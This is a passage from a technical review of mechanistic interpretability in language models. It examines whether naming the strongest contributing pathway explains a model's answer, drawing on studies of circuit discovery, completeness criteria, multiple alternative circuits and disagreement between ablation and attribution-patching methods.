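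Only Llama has a core of one neuron. In Qwen, the larger of the two core neurons carries about 35% by itself, and Ahmad and colleagues describe Gemma's pair as equals. Naming only the strongest neuron in Gemma would leave out one that matters about as much, unless the pair counts as a single pathway. All four models still gave the correct verdict on average after the full swap, partly because later neurons respond in proportion to the change and mostly offset it. The search also considered only units whose output raises or lowers words such as "true", "false" or "fake", so it could have missed a strong contributor without such an obvious link to particular words.

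None of this refutes the standard, which requires only the largest contribution, not a majority. But a simple verdict on a well-known fact is a favourable case. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked at concentration more broadly by searching for the subgraph of a given size that best reproduces a model's output. A small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the model's top-ranked next words, and denser computation in later layers refined the rest. So a short account may explain a model's rough prediction better than its exact probabilities, although even a small subgraph usually has many nodes.

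### Methods that keep the largest contributions

Researchers looked for "critical pathways" in image classifiers before they applied similar ideas to language models. An early approach was to find the smallest group of neurons that preserved the network's response to an image. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) argued that such a group doesn't necessarily carry the important information in the image. They instead selected neurons by how much each neuron contributed to the response.

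For language models, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use contribution to trace a single prediction backwards. Their method starts from the residual stream above the last token, just before the model computes its scores. This vector is a sum of other vectors, which come from the layer below and from attention heads and the MLP. For a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ is

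$$\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector therefore counts for more the closer it is to the total. The algorithm keeps every incoming connection whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, moves to the nodes at the other end of those connections, and repeats the procedure until it reaches the input.

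In the three-pathway example, the output is 3.0, and A, B and C write 2.0, 0 and 1.0. This gives $p_A = 2$, $p_B = 0$ and $p_C = 1$, so A has an importance of 2/3 and C has an importance of 1/3. At $\tau = 0.04$, the value Ferrando and Voita use for the sentence about Mary and John, both A and C remain. The threshold would have to be at least 1/3 and below 2/3 to keep only A.

Their routes for that task in GPT-2 small consist largely of the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, plus several heads that are active on every example. These extra heads disappear when the researchers subtract the result for sentences with three different names, which illustrates Lewis's point about contrasts. The method needs one forward pass and took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search by patching.

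The threshold measures a connection's importance at one step, not its importance for the answer. If one connection supplies 5% of the final vector and another supplies 5% of the node behind it, both survive at $\tau = 0.04$, although the chain of two supplies only about 0.25% of the final vector. The method also measures closeness to the whole residual stream, much of which may have nothing to do with choosing "Mary" over "John".

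*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a method that does multiply along the chain. The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given input and tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the candidate answers, and error terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong. The connections are linear because the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed at their original values.

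Such a graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so they prune it as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The result is a matrix $A$ that records what fraction of each node's input comes from each other node.
2. Add up the influence over routes of every length, $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$, and weight it by the probabilities of the candidate answers.
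3. Rank the nodes by this influence and keep those at the top that together account for about 80%.
4. Do the same for the connections between the remaining nodes, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence.

This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 connections. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graph manageable. On a sample of 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct connection to the answer did.

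If A and C are the only nodes feeding the answer in the three-pathway example, their shares of influence are again 2/3 and 1/3. The published pseudocode keeps nodes only as long as their running total stays at or below the threshold. A contributes 67%, and adding C would bring the total to 100%, so this rule keeps A and discards C. Here, pruning gives the same explanation as the strongest-pathway standard.

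A pruned graph from a real model often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and the researchers group similar features by hand before they describe it. In one example, the prompt gives the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and the model completes it with "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each of which supplies one letter. Naming only the strongest path would explain just one of the three letters the model added. Because step 1 ignores signs, the ranking can also include features that worked against the answer. The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph, probably because it acts by changing attention weights, which the method treats as given.

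Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, come closer to treating an explanation as one chain. They study general skills in GPT-2 small, such as induction, which means continuing "A B … A" with "B". They split each layer into 29 parts that add up exactly to its output, prune the network on many samples, and list the linear chains of components that remain. They do the same for two altered versions of each text, one without the skill and one that reduces the prediction to one based on the last token alone. They keep the chains that appear for the original text but for neither altered version in a large enough fraction of samples, and report that a threshold of 0.6 to 0.7 best balances the number of chains against performance.

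This leaves between 325 and 622 chains per skill. After these chains were removed, the model gave its original answer in at most 8% of samples, compared with 18 to 30% after 500 random paths were removed. However, removing the chains for one skill did about as much damage on samples of the other skills, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the chains are specific to each skill. The researchers attribute much of this overlap to simpler skills being part of more complex ones.

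*Skill Path* selects chains by how regularly they recur, so a chain with a small effect could rank above one with a large effect. It also describes a skill across thousands of texts rather than explaining one answer, and Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the chains can't fully recover the model's output. The two tracing methods are therefore better precedents for the standard. Both give priority to larger contributions, but neither includes only the largest one.

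### Minimality

Researchers who look for circuits usually prefer small ones. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025), for example, presents it as an advance that its circuits are smaller than those of earlier methods at the same task performance. It also reports that many neurons inside supposedly important components are irrelevant. Wang and colleagues gave this preference a formal shape in their study of GPT-2 small, with a criterion they called minimality. Let $F(S)$ be the logit difference when only the components in $S$ work normally. A circuit $G$ is minimal if, for every component $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of other components in $G$ for which

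$$\big|\,F(G \setminus K) - F\big(G \setminus (K \cup \{v\})\big)\,\big|$$

is large. In words, every component must make a difference at least once, possibly only after the removal of some others. The set $K$ is there because redundant components can each look useless while the rest are intact.

Minimality excludes pathways that contribute nothing, but it doesn't require the shortest account. In the three-pathway example, the circuit of A alone is minimal, since removing A lowers its output from 2.0 to 0. The circuit of A and C is also minimal, and it reproduces the full output of 3.0. The circuit of all three is minimal too, because although removing B alone makes no difference, removing it after A ($K = \{A\}$) lowers the output from 2.8 to 1.0. Wang and colleagues combined minimality with their sufficiency test and with completeness, which requires the circuit to behave like the full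 model when the same parts are removed from both. Sufficiency and completeness both favour longer accounts.

A search can aim for shortness more directly. In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, an earlier version of *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) set each connection to zero in turn and permanently removed it if the model's top answer stayed the same. They describe the result as nearly the smallest subgraph that still works. If we apply this rule to whole pathways in the example, in the order A, B, C, removing A leaves 2.8 and removing B as well leaves 1.0, so the right answer still wins and only C remains. In the order C, B, A, only A remains, and in the order A, C, B, only B does. Each pathway is enough on its own to get the answer right, so preferring short explanations doesn't determine which one to name.

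The size of the contribution can decide which explanation is better. A writes 2.0 in the normal run, C writes 1.0 and B writes nothing, so A better explains this answer, at least if contribution means direct effect. Probably the best formal argument for the standard is that minimality limits how much an explanation may contain and contribution determines what to include. This argument works only if the explanation only needs to account for the choice of answer. If it has to reproduce the model's logit difference, A alone provides just two thirds of it.

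### Stating the share

Even a pathway responsible for slightly more than half of an effect leaves nearly half of it unexplained. A defender of naming only that pathway can reply that the explanation may include the pathway's share of the effect. For example, it could say, "Swapping neuron 11065 in layer 18 with its value on the opposite statement reduced Llama's verdict margin by 53%." If it said only that the neuron "was the strongest contributor," readers might ignore everything else. Adding the share takes little extra work, because the researcher already has the model's total margin from the normal run and doesn't need to map the other 459,000 neurons.

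This reply improves the standard. If the strongest of ten similar pathways contributes 11%, the explanation still names the right pathway, but the reader can see how little of the answer it accounts for. The share needs a stated measure and total. The same 53% becomes 26% when the total is a complete reversal of the verdict. In the three-pathway example, A supplies 2.0 of 3.0 by direct effect but only 0.2 of 3.0 by ablation.

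One pathway's share also doesn't show how the rest of the margin is divided. Qwen's larger neuron carries about 35%, and it matters a good deal whether the next pathway carries 34% or 1%. A researcher can find out only by measuring the other pathways.

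## The case against naming only one pathway

Stating a pathway's share shows how much of an answer the explanation leaves out, but not whether the rest of the model could have done the same job or whether another researcher could have named a different pathway on equally good evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation should include everything the model uses for a task, and they turned this into a test that a single pathway rarely passes. Other researchers doubt that a task has only one mechanism. Neither group discusses the strongest-pathway standard by name, so readers have to infer how far their results count against it.

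### The completeness criterion

A circuit can do a task as well as the full model and still omit part of what the model uses. In an imaginary model with two identical parallel circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, $C_1$ alone can reproduce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues want the explanation to include both circuits, because the model uses both. Comparing $C_1$ with the full model can't reveal that $C_2$ is missing, but removing $C_1$ from both the explanation and the model can, because the explanation is then empty while the model can still do the task using $C_2$.

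The completeness criterion extends this check to every possible removal. Let $C$ be the circuit, $M$ the full model, and $F$, as before, the logit difference with only the components in brackets working. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\big|\,F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

should be small. The circuit without $K$ should behave like the model without $K$.

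In the three-pathway example, the circuit of A and C matches the model's output of 3.0. When $K$ is A, removing it leaves the circuit with only C, which gives 1.0, while the model still gives 2.8 because B compensates. The incompleteness score is 1.8, so the circuit fails the completeness test.

| Circuit | Output (model: 3.0) | Gap with nothing removed | Largest gap for any $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
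| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| A and C | 3.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| A and B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit of A and B never matches the model's output, but its largest gap is smaller than that of the circuit of A and C. If the criterion compares circuits by their largest gap, it can therefore favour including a pathway that wrote nothing over one that supplied a third of the output.

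If an explanation names a single pathway $p$, testing it for completeness means checking only two subsets, the empty one and $p$ itself. The first check requires $p$ alone to give about the same output as the whole model. The second requires the model without $p$ to do about as badly as a model with everything ablated. A single pathway is therefore complete only if it is both sufficient and necessary, but the strongest-pathway standard requires neither.

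The criterion is hard to satisfy even for a long explanation. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which have about 67 million subsets. That is too many to test, so they sampled subsets in three ways. Removing random sets of heads produced only small gaps, as did removing whole classes such as the name movers. They then built up $K$ by adding, at each step, the component that widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets responsible mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation.

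The researchers also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that write against the right answer. It did the task about as well as the larger one, but removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The two circuits did about equally badly against the step-by-step search. Including the backups therefore improved the explanation for the removals researchers would likely try, but not for the worst ones. A circuit that passes the sampled tests may still fail for some $K$ that nobody has found.

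### Counting every explanation of a small network

Even a complete circuit may not be the only one that passes the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 circuits had perfect accuracy.

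For each of these circuits, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that could describe what its neurons computed. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also tried the reverse approach, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To count as a match, the neurons had to respond to swapped values as the algorithm would. Two different algorithms for XOR fitted the same network, in a total of 159 ways.

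As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that the circuit-first search found rose from 38 to 910,000. The search undercounted them because it skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one explanation of this kind. Training a network to compute more logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Language models learn far more tasks, so they could have fewer alternative explanations than these results suggest, but nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits to check.

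The count of 85 probably overstates the problem for the strongest-pathway standard. Méloux and colleagues didn't require these circuits to be minimal, so some may be copies of others with an unnecessary connection added. Perfect accuracy is also all-or-nothing, so a measure of contribution could still rank circuits that tie on it. Choosing the simplest circuit could also break the tie, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

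### Different circuits for one task in GPT-2 small

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative mechanisms in pretrained language models. They challenge what they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the assumption that a model performs each function through a single mechanism, or nearly so. They consider this assumption widespread but mostly implicit, as when researchers set out to find "the" subgraph responsible for a behaviour.

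They started from DiscoGP, a search method that attaches an adjustable number $l_e$ to every connection $e$ in the model. Training changes these numbers until a small set of connections does the task by itself while all the others are set to zero. The training objective also favours sets whose removal leaves the rest of the network unable to do the task. After one search has found a set $R$, the researchers run another with an extra penalty:

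$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

$E$ is the set of all connections, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that increases as the search more strongly favours keeping $e$. Reusing a connection from $R$ raises the penalty, which pushes the new search towards other connections.

On the indirect object task, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the roughly 32,500 connections in GPT-2 small. Each scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them, though that is about twice the 46 or so expected by chance. On eight other test sets, covering grammar and Python code, pairs of circuits were 91% to 100% accurate and overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

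The overlap depends heavily on what the researchers compare:

| Circuits compared on the indirect object task | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two circuits, with the penalty | 4.1% of connections |
| Two circuits, different random starts, no penalty | 18.5% of connections |
| Twenty circuits, with the penalty | 0.15% of connections (11 of 7,382) |
| Twenty circuits, different random starts, no penalty | 0.30% of connections (20 of 6,560) |
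| Two circuits, with the penalty, counting components | 64.2% of components |

The last row matters most for anyone who thinks of a pathway as a single head. Each of the two circuits uses around 70% of the model's components, so they differ much more in how the components are connected than in which components they include. The figures for twenty circuits overstate how much the circuits differ, because the overlap can only shrink as more circuits are compared. Eleven connections appeared in all twenty circuits despite a penalty on reusing them, while random selection would almost certainly have produced none.

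The overlap between circuits also depends on how strict the search is. When another method, Edge Pruning, was trained only to favour the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words, the smallest overlap was 34%. Chen, Jin and colleagues think the stricter score makes the results look stable by retaining connections that have little to do with the task. But the overlap may also be higher because fewer circuits can account for that much of the output.

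The 11 shared connections alone were enough to get more than 90% of the sentences right. The researchers searched these connections and found a chain of three that got 86.7% right. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output. When the researchers barred DiscoGP from using these three connections, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

The researchers conclude that no single connection is indispensable, despite the seemingly good evidence for one essential pathway. When they separated the sentences by whether the giver's name comes first or second, they found working circuits for each group without the three connections. Cutting any one of the three in the full model also left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, worse than guessing. A single cut already breaks the chain, so losing the chain can't be the whole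 reason for this drop.

### The argument from subset sums

Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. It has three steps:

1. **Contributions add up.** The researchers leave out normalisation and assume that, on the prompts in question, each connection $e$ adds a fixed amount $\mathbf{J}_e(x)$ to the logits. The logits of a circuit $C$ are then approximately $\mathbf{z}_0(x) + \sum_{e \in C} \mathbf{J}_e(x)$, where $\mathbf{z}_0(x)$ comes from a reference run.
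2. **Different sets have nearly the same sum.** There are $\binom{E}{s}$ ways to choose $s$ connections out of $E$. If no connection changes any logit by more than $B$, every sum lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. Dividing this range into steps of size $\delta$, for $D$ logits over all the prompts, gives at most $(\lceil 2sB/\delta \rceil + 1)^D$ cells. When there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must share a cell, so their logits differ by at most $\delta$. If a cell is crowded enough, two of its circuits also have few connections in common.
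3. **Small differences don't change the answer.** Suppose the full model's top answer leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt. If every logit of a circuit is within less than $\gamma/2$ of the model's, the top answer stays the same, because its lead shrinks by less than $\gamma$.

For example, if four contributions are 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2, the first two add up to 2.0 and so do the last two. The two pairs are separate circuits with nothing in common, but they produce the same output.

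All four together, however, give 4.0. The second step shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The third step also needs them to agree with the model, which the researchers assume. Without that assumption, two small circuits could give the same wrong answer. The experiments provide the evidence that small circuits work, and the argument makes it less surprising that there are several.

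The counting guarantee is also weak for a model as small as GPT-2 small. The proof counts one removable contribution for each of the 156 heads and MLP layers, so there are at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Each additional logit at least doubles the number of cells in the formula. If the proof tracks the logits of two names, it can guarantee that two circuits share a cell for fewer than 80 sentences, and only on the coarsest grid. Real contributions may coincide far more often than the worst case allows. The circuits in the experiments were also chosen from about 32,500 connections, which have far more subsets, but the effects of connections along a chain don't simply add up.

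### Disjoint groups of neurons behind one answer

The experiments on GPT-2 small concern circuits for a whole task. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual answers, following a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Removing 18 selected neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. The selected group mattered, but the demonstration didn't show whether all 18 neurons were needed or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

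Yavuz tested this in three smaller models, with questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must first identify the main character, Simba, who is the "bridge" to the answer, Scar. The score is the logit of the final answer minus the logit of the bridge, and the answer flips to the bridge when the score falls below zero.

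For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons whose activations, copied from the easier question about the main character, lowered the score. Six had the largest measured effects and six came next in a gradient-based estimate. Yavuz then patched all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of the group, in each case only at the last token of the prompt. (A separate experiment in the same paper, on capital cities, concerns the choice of replacement values.)

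| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last row shows that for 17 of the 28 questions whose answers the full group flipped, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. If a researcher had found only one of these subsets and called it the pathway behind the answer, the evidence for the other would have been just as good.

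Part of the effect of copying activations is general disruption, so a flipped answer doesn't necessarily mean that information about Simba replaced Scar. Copying activations from a two-step question on another subject also removed 85% to 92% of the original margin in the median case. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by logits, without checking what the models would have written. Yavuz did check the written answers for four small subsets on the Lion King question in Qwen, but those all contained the same two neurons, so they weren't disjoint.

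The result is also less damaging to a ranking of single neurons than to a claim about a unique group. The sum of the neurons' separate effects, scaled down somewhat, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. When effects are this close to additive, it still makes sense to ask which neuron contributed most, even if several combinations can flip the answer.

### Replies to the objections

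Disjoint subsets were common mainly when the model was unsure. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. We would expect this from near-additive effects, because when an answer is only slightly ahead, many small groups can each remove its lead, and some of those groups will have no neuron in common. A defender of the standard could therefore restrict it to confident answers. But this finding is only exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen, and the confident and unsure answers were to different questions. In the other nine confident cases, any two flipping subsets shared at least one neuron, but not necessarily the same one each time. For example, any two of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} overlap, but no neuron is in all three.

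Another reply is that a pathway can be able to produce an answer without having produced it. In the three-pathway example, B could give the right answer by itself but wrote nothing in the normal run. This reply is a reconstruction, though Yavuz draws a similar distinction. On that account, finding a group whose removal changes the answer proves that one intervention is enough to change it, but doesn't describe the mechanism the model needs.

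The three-connection chain in GPT-2 small chooses "Mary", even though it runs through head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues found normally attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. This is probably because the chain supplies only the information the head copies, and nothing that directs its attention. The head would then attend equally to every word and lower each name's score every time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice, so it would lose more than "Mary". If this is right, the chain gets the answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

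Chen, Jin and colleagues maintain that their circuits are active in the model's normal operation and are therefore not mere backups. But setting everything outside a circuit to zero also changes what the components inside it receive, so the circuit's success in isolation doesn't show what it does in the normal run. A further result makes it doubtful that the two large circuits are independent. When the researchers removed the first from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about as good as guessing, although all but 96 of the second circuit's connections were still there. In Wang and colleagues' model with two parallel circuits, the second would have carried on. Here, either the second circuit depends on the shared connections or the rest of the network interferes with it. (Chen and colleagues count this drop in accuracy as evidence that the first circuit is "complete". It corresponds to the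 single case in which $K$ is the whole circuit, so it is a much weaker test than the one Wang and colleagues proposed.)

This reply doesn't work if two pathways both produced the answer, as in the model with two parallel circuits. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and nothing about the run then gives a reason to name one pathway over the other.

Complete accounts may also grow too long to use, since listing every alternative might mean describing most of the model. In the three-pathway example, only the full model has no gap for any $K$. In GPT-2 small, 26 heads were not enough to pass the hardest test. The twenty circuits found with the overlap penalty together contain 7,382 connections, almost a quarter of the network, and the last search still added 141 new ones.

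An explanation can omit alternative pathways to stay short, but it shouldn't imply that there are none. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position on which several explanations can be acceptable if they help people predict or control the model. Chen, Jin and colleagues recommend treating a discovered circuit as one of many that can do the task. Both positions allow short explanations, but those explanations make a weaker claim. Showing that a circuit can produce "Mary" doesn't show how much it contributed when the model did produce "Mary", and the strongest-pathway standard depends on that amount.

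## Whether the choice of measurement decides the winner

In the three-pathway example, A is the strongest pathway by direct effect and C by ablation. If real models usually behaved like this, which pathway was strongest would depend more on the method than on the model. Most of the evidence concerns whole circuits or long rankings rather than the single top-ranked pathway, so it bears on the standard only indirectly.

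### 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale tested whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would report the same explanation. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices: the objective of the discovery method, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold that sets the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, so an analyst could defend any combination. One of the planned objectives crashed in the software library, which left 15,840 combinations.

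A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for human overseers, which gives the dominant layer band and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because its own variation would have mixed with that of the circuits. In 8,279 cases no circuit passed the threshold, so only $N = 7{,}561$ combinations produced a statement. If $n_c$ of them produced statement $c$, the fraction of pairs that disagree is

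$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

This came to 73.2%, out of a possible 89% or so for the nine statements that occurred. The statements named early layers in 47.9% of cases, late layers in 43.6% and middle layers in 8.5%.

Much of this disagreement is between very small circuits and very large ones. A third of the combinations produced circuits of 10 connections, while more than a quarter produced circuits of 10,000, almost a third of the network. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, which the totals imply was "early" and "distributed". These circuits make up 87% of the cases with that statement. In circuits this large, "early" may reveal little about where the largest contributions come from. The program appears to base its statement on which components a circuit touches, since Mahale notes that a random circuit touching all 156 heads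 and MLP layers can produce only one statement.

Mahale therefore also reduced the statement to the layer band and compared only circuits of equal size. Now 27.1% of pairs disagreed, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the discovered circuits do reflect something about the model, although the layer band still depends heavily on the analyst's choices.

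The 27.1% averages very different cases. When the statement included the size class, about 45% of pairs disagreed among circuits of 10 connections, compared with 73% for random circuits of that size. No pairs disagreed among circuits of 5,000 or more connections. An explanation that names one pathway is closer to the small circuits, so its disagreement rate may be higher than 27.1%. But the smallest circuits got only about 51% of the sentences right by themselves, barely better than guessing, so few researchers would publish one as an account of the task.

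No single choice accounted for the disagreement in the full statements. If all analysts used the same metric, 59.4% of pairs would still disagree. The figure would be 70.1% if they used the same type of ablation and 73.1% if they used the same random seed.

The circuits in Mahale's experiment were not interchangeable, because they often got different sentences right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, hardly more than their accuracies alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. By contrast, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, changed the statistics of the inputs, kept the task the same, and found circuits that looked different but computed the same thing.

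The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Comprehensiveness, a metric based on how much worse the model does without the circuit, accounts for 52% of the surviving combinations instead of the planned 25%, because the threshold rejected most circuits scored by the other metrics. Mahale plans to replicate the study on Pythia-160M.

### Twelve neurons that hardly vary

A component can rank high by zero ablation without carrying anything specific to the answer. Yavuz found a group of such neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The model answered 10 questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options, such as Paris and Stockholm. The score was the logit difference between the right letter and the wrong one. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in the same way as for the two-step questions, but by the effect of setting neurons in two layers to zero, and then replaced the outputs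 of all 12 at once:

| Replacement | Median loss of margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from other questions with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from other questions with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Zero, for 12 random neurons instead | 0% |

The swaps had almost no effect because the neurons' outputs were nearly the same on every question. A typical output had a size of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from that neuron's average on the other questions. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on all 10 questions, and still did when Yavuz exchanged the two options.

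The loss of 27% shows that the model's preference for the right answer depends on these neurons producing their usual output, but not that they help the model tell Paris from Stockholm. The swaps test this more directly, and they provide no evidence that the neurons carry information about a particular city. The neurons could still carry information that all 10 questions share, such as that the answer should be a letter. The swaps wouldn't detect this, because a value from another question would carry it too. So if we explained the model's choice of Paris by pointing to neuron 692, we would be citing a neuron that was equally active when the answer was another city.

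The usual checks didn't reveal the problem. Random neurons had no effect, the 12 neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on 10 new questions. Yavuz recommends a control that takes values from related inputs. But the experiment was small, and selecting neurons by zero ablation favours those with a large, steady output, whose normal values are furthest from zero.

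The two kinds of ablation sometimes agree. For the two-step questions, such as the one about *The Lion King*, Yavuz also selected a group of neurons by zero ablation in Qwen3-1.7B. Zeroing that group lowered the margin by a median of 1.31 times its original size, and substituting values from a different question lowered it by 1.37 times. These neurons' outputs did vary with the question in a way that affected the answer.

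### When a constant signal belongs in the circuit

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) had already shown why zero ablation and swaps can disagree. It used a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because the model was compiled from a written program instead of trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation swaps in identical information from another input, so the connection can be left out.

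Earlier researchers had concluded that three circuit-discovery algorithms partly failed on this model. The apparent failure came largely from a difference in what counted as part of the task, because the algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation of it, while the supposedly correct circuit assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both and had all three algorithms score connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

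Miller and colleagues also retested the 26-head circuit for the indirect object task, which originally scored 87%. Under other reasonable choices, such as ablating connections instead of heads or ablating at every token position, the score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. Averaging the percentages for individual sentences also gave a much higher score than calculating one percentage from the averages. These tests show that the circuit's score depends on the procedure, but they don't show that another circuit would have scored best, because they kept the circuit fixed. However, researchers choose what to include in a circuit partly by such scores. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

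### How often the methods agree

Two methods can also disagree when they are meant to measure the same quantity. Attribution patching is a fast estimate of activation patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares how the two methods rank attention heads in several models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B.

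The top of the ranking was more reliable in some cases, but not always right. One task gives GPT-2 small a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 41. On average, 70% of attribution patching's top five heads were also in the top five by real patching. On the indirect object task, real patching ranked head 4.11, a duplicate token head, 7th, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because its estimate was 4.4 times too low.

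Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way later parts of the network respond to the patch. Their correction uses the curvature of the score, i.e. how the gradient itself changes. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, they add

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

to the estimate. This moved head 4.11 up to 12th. A version that divides the patch into five smaller steps raised the top-five agreement on the year task to 83%. Disagreement of this sort is simply error, and researchers can reduce it with more computation. The one-step correction can still miss a backup that switches on abruptly. In the three-pathway example, the curvature at A's normal output is zero, so the correction would change nothing.

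Two fast methods can agree even less. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG, the method with integrated gradients, with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal whose total stays the same as it passes back through the layers. Across five models and six tasks, the two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components found in either circuit, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Comparing the two methods can't show which is more accurate.

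A benchmark might seem able to settle which method to trust. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, scored methods by how closely their circuits matched the full model at many sizes. They also trained a model to use a known circuit, so that they could check the rankings against it. The results on the indirect object task included these:

| Method | Mismatch, GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Mismatch, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
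|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

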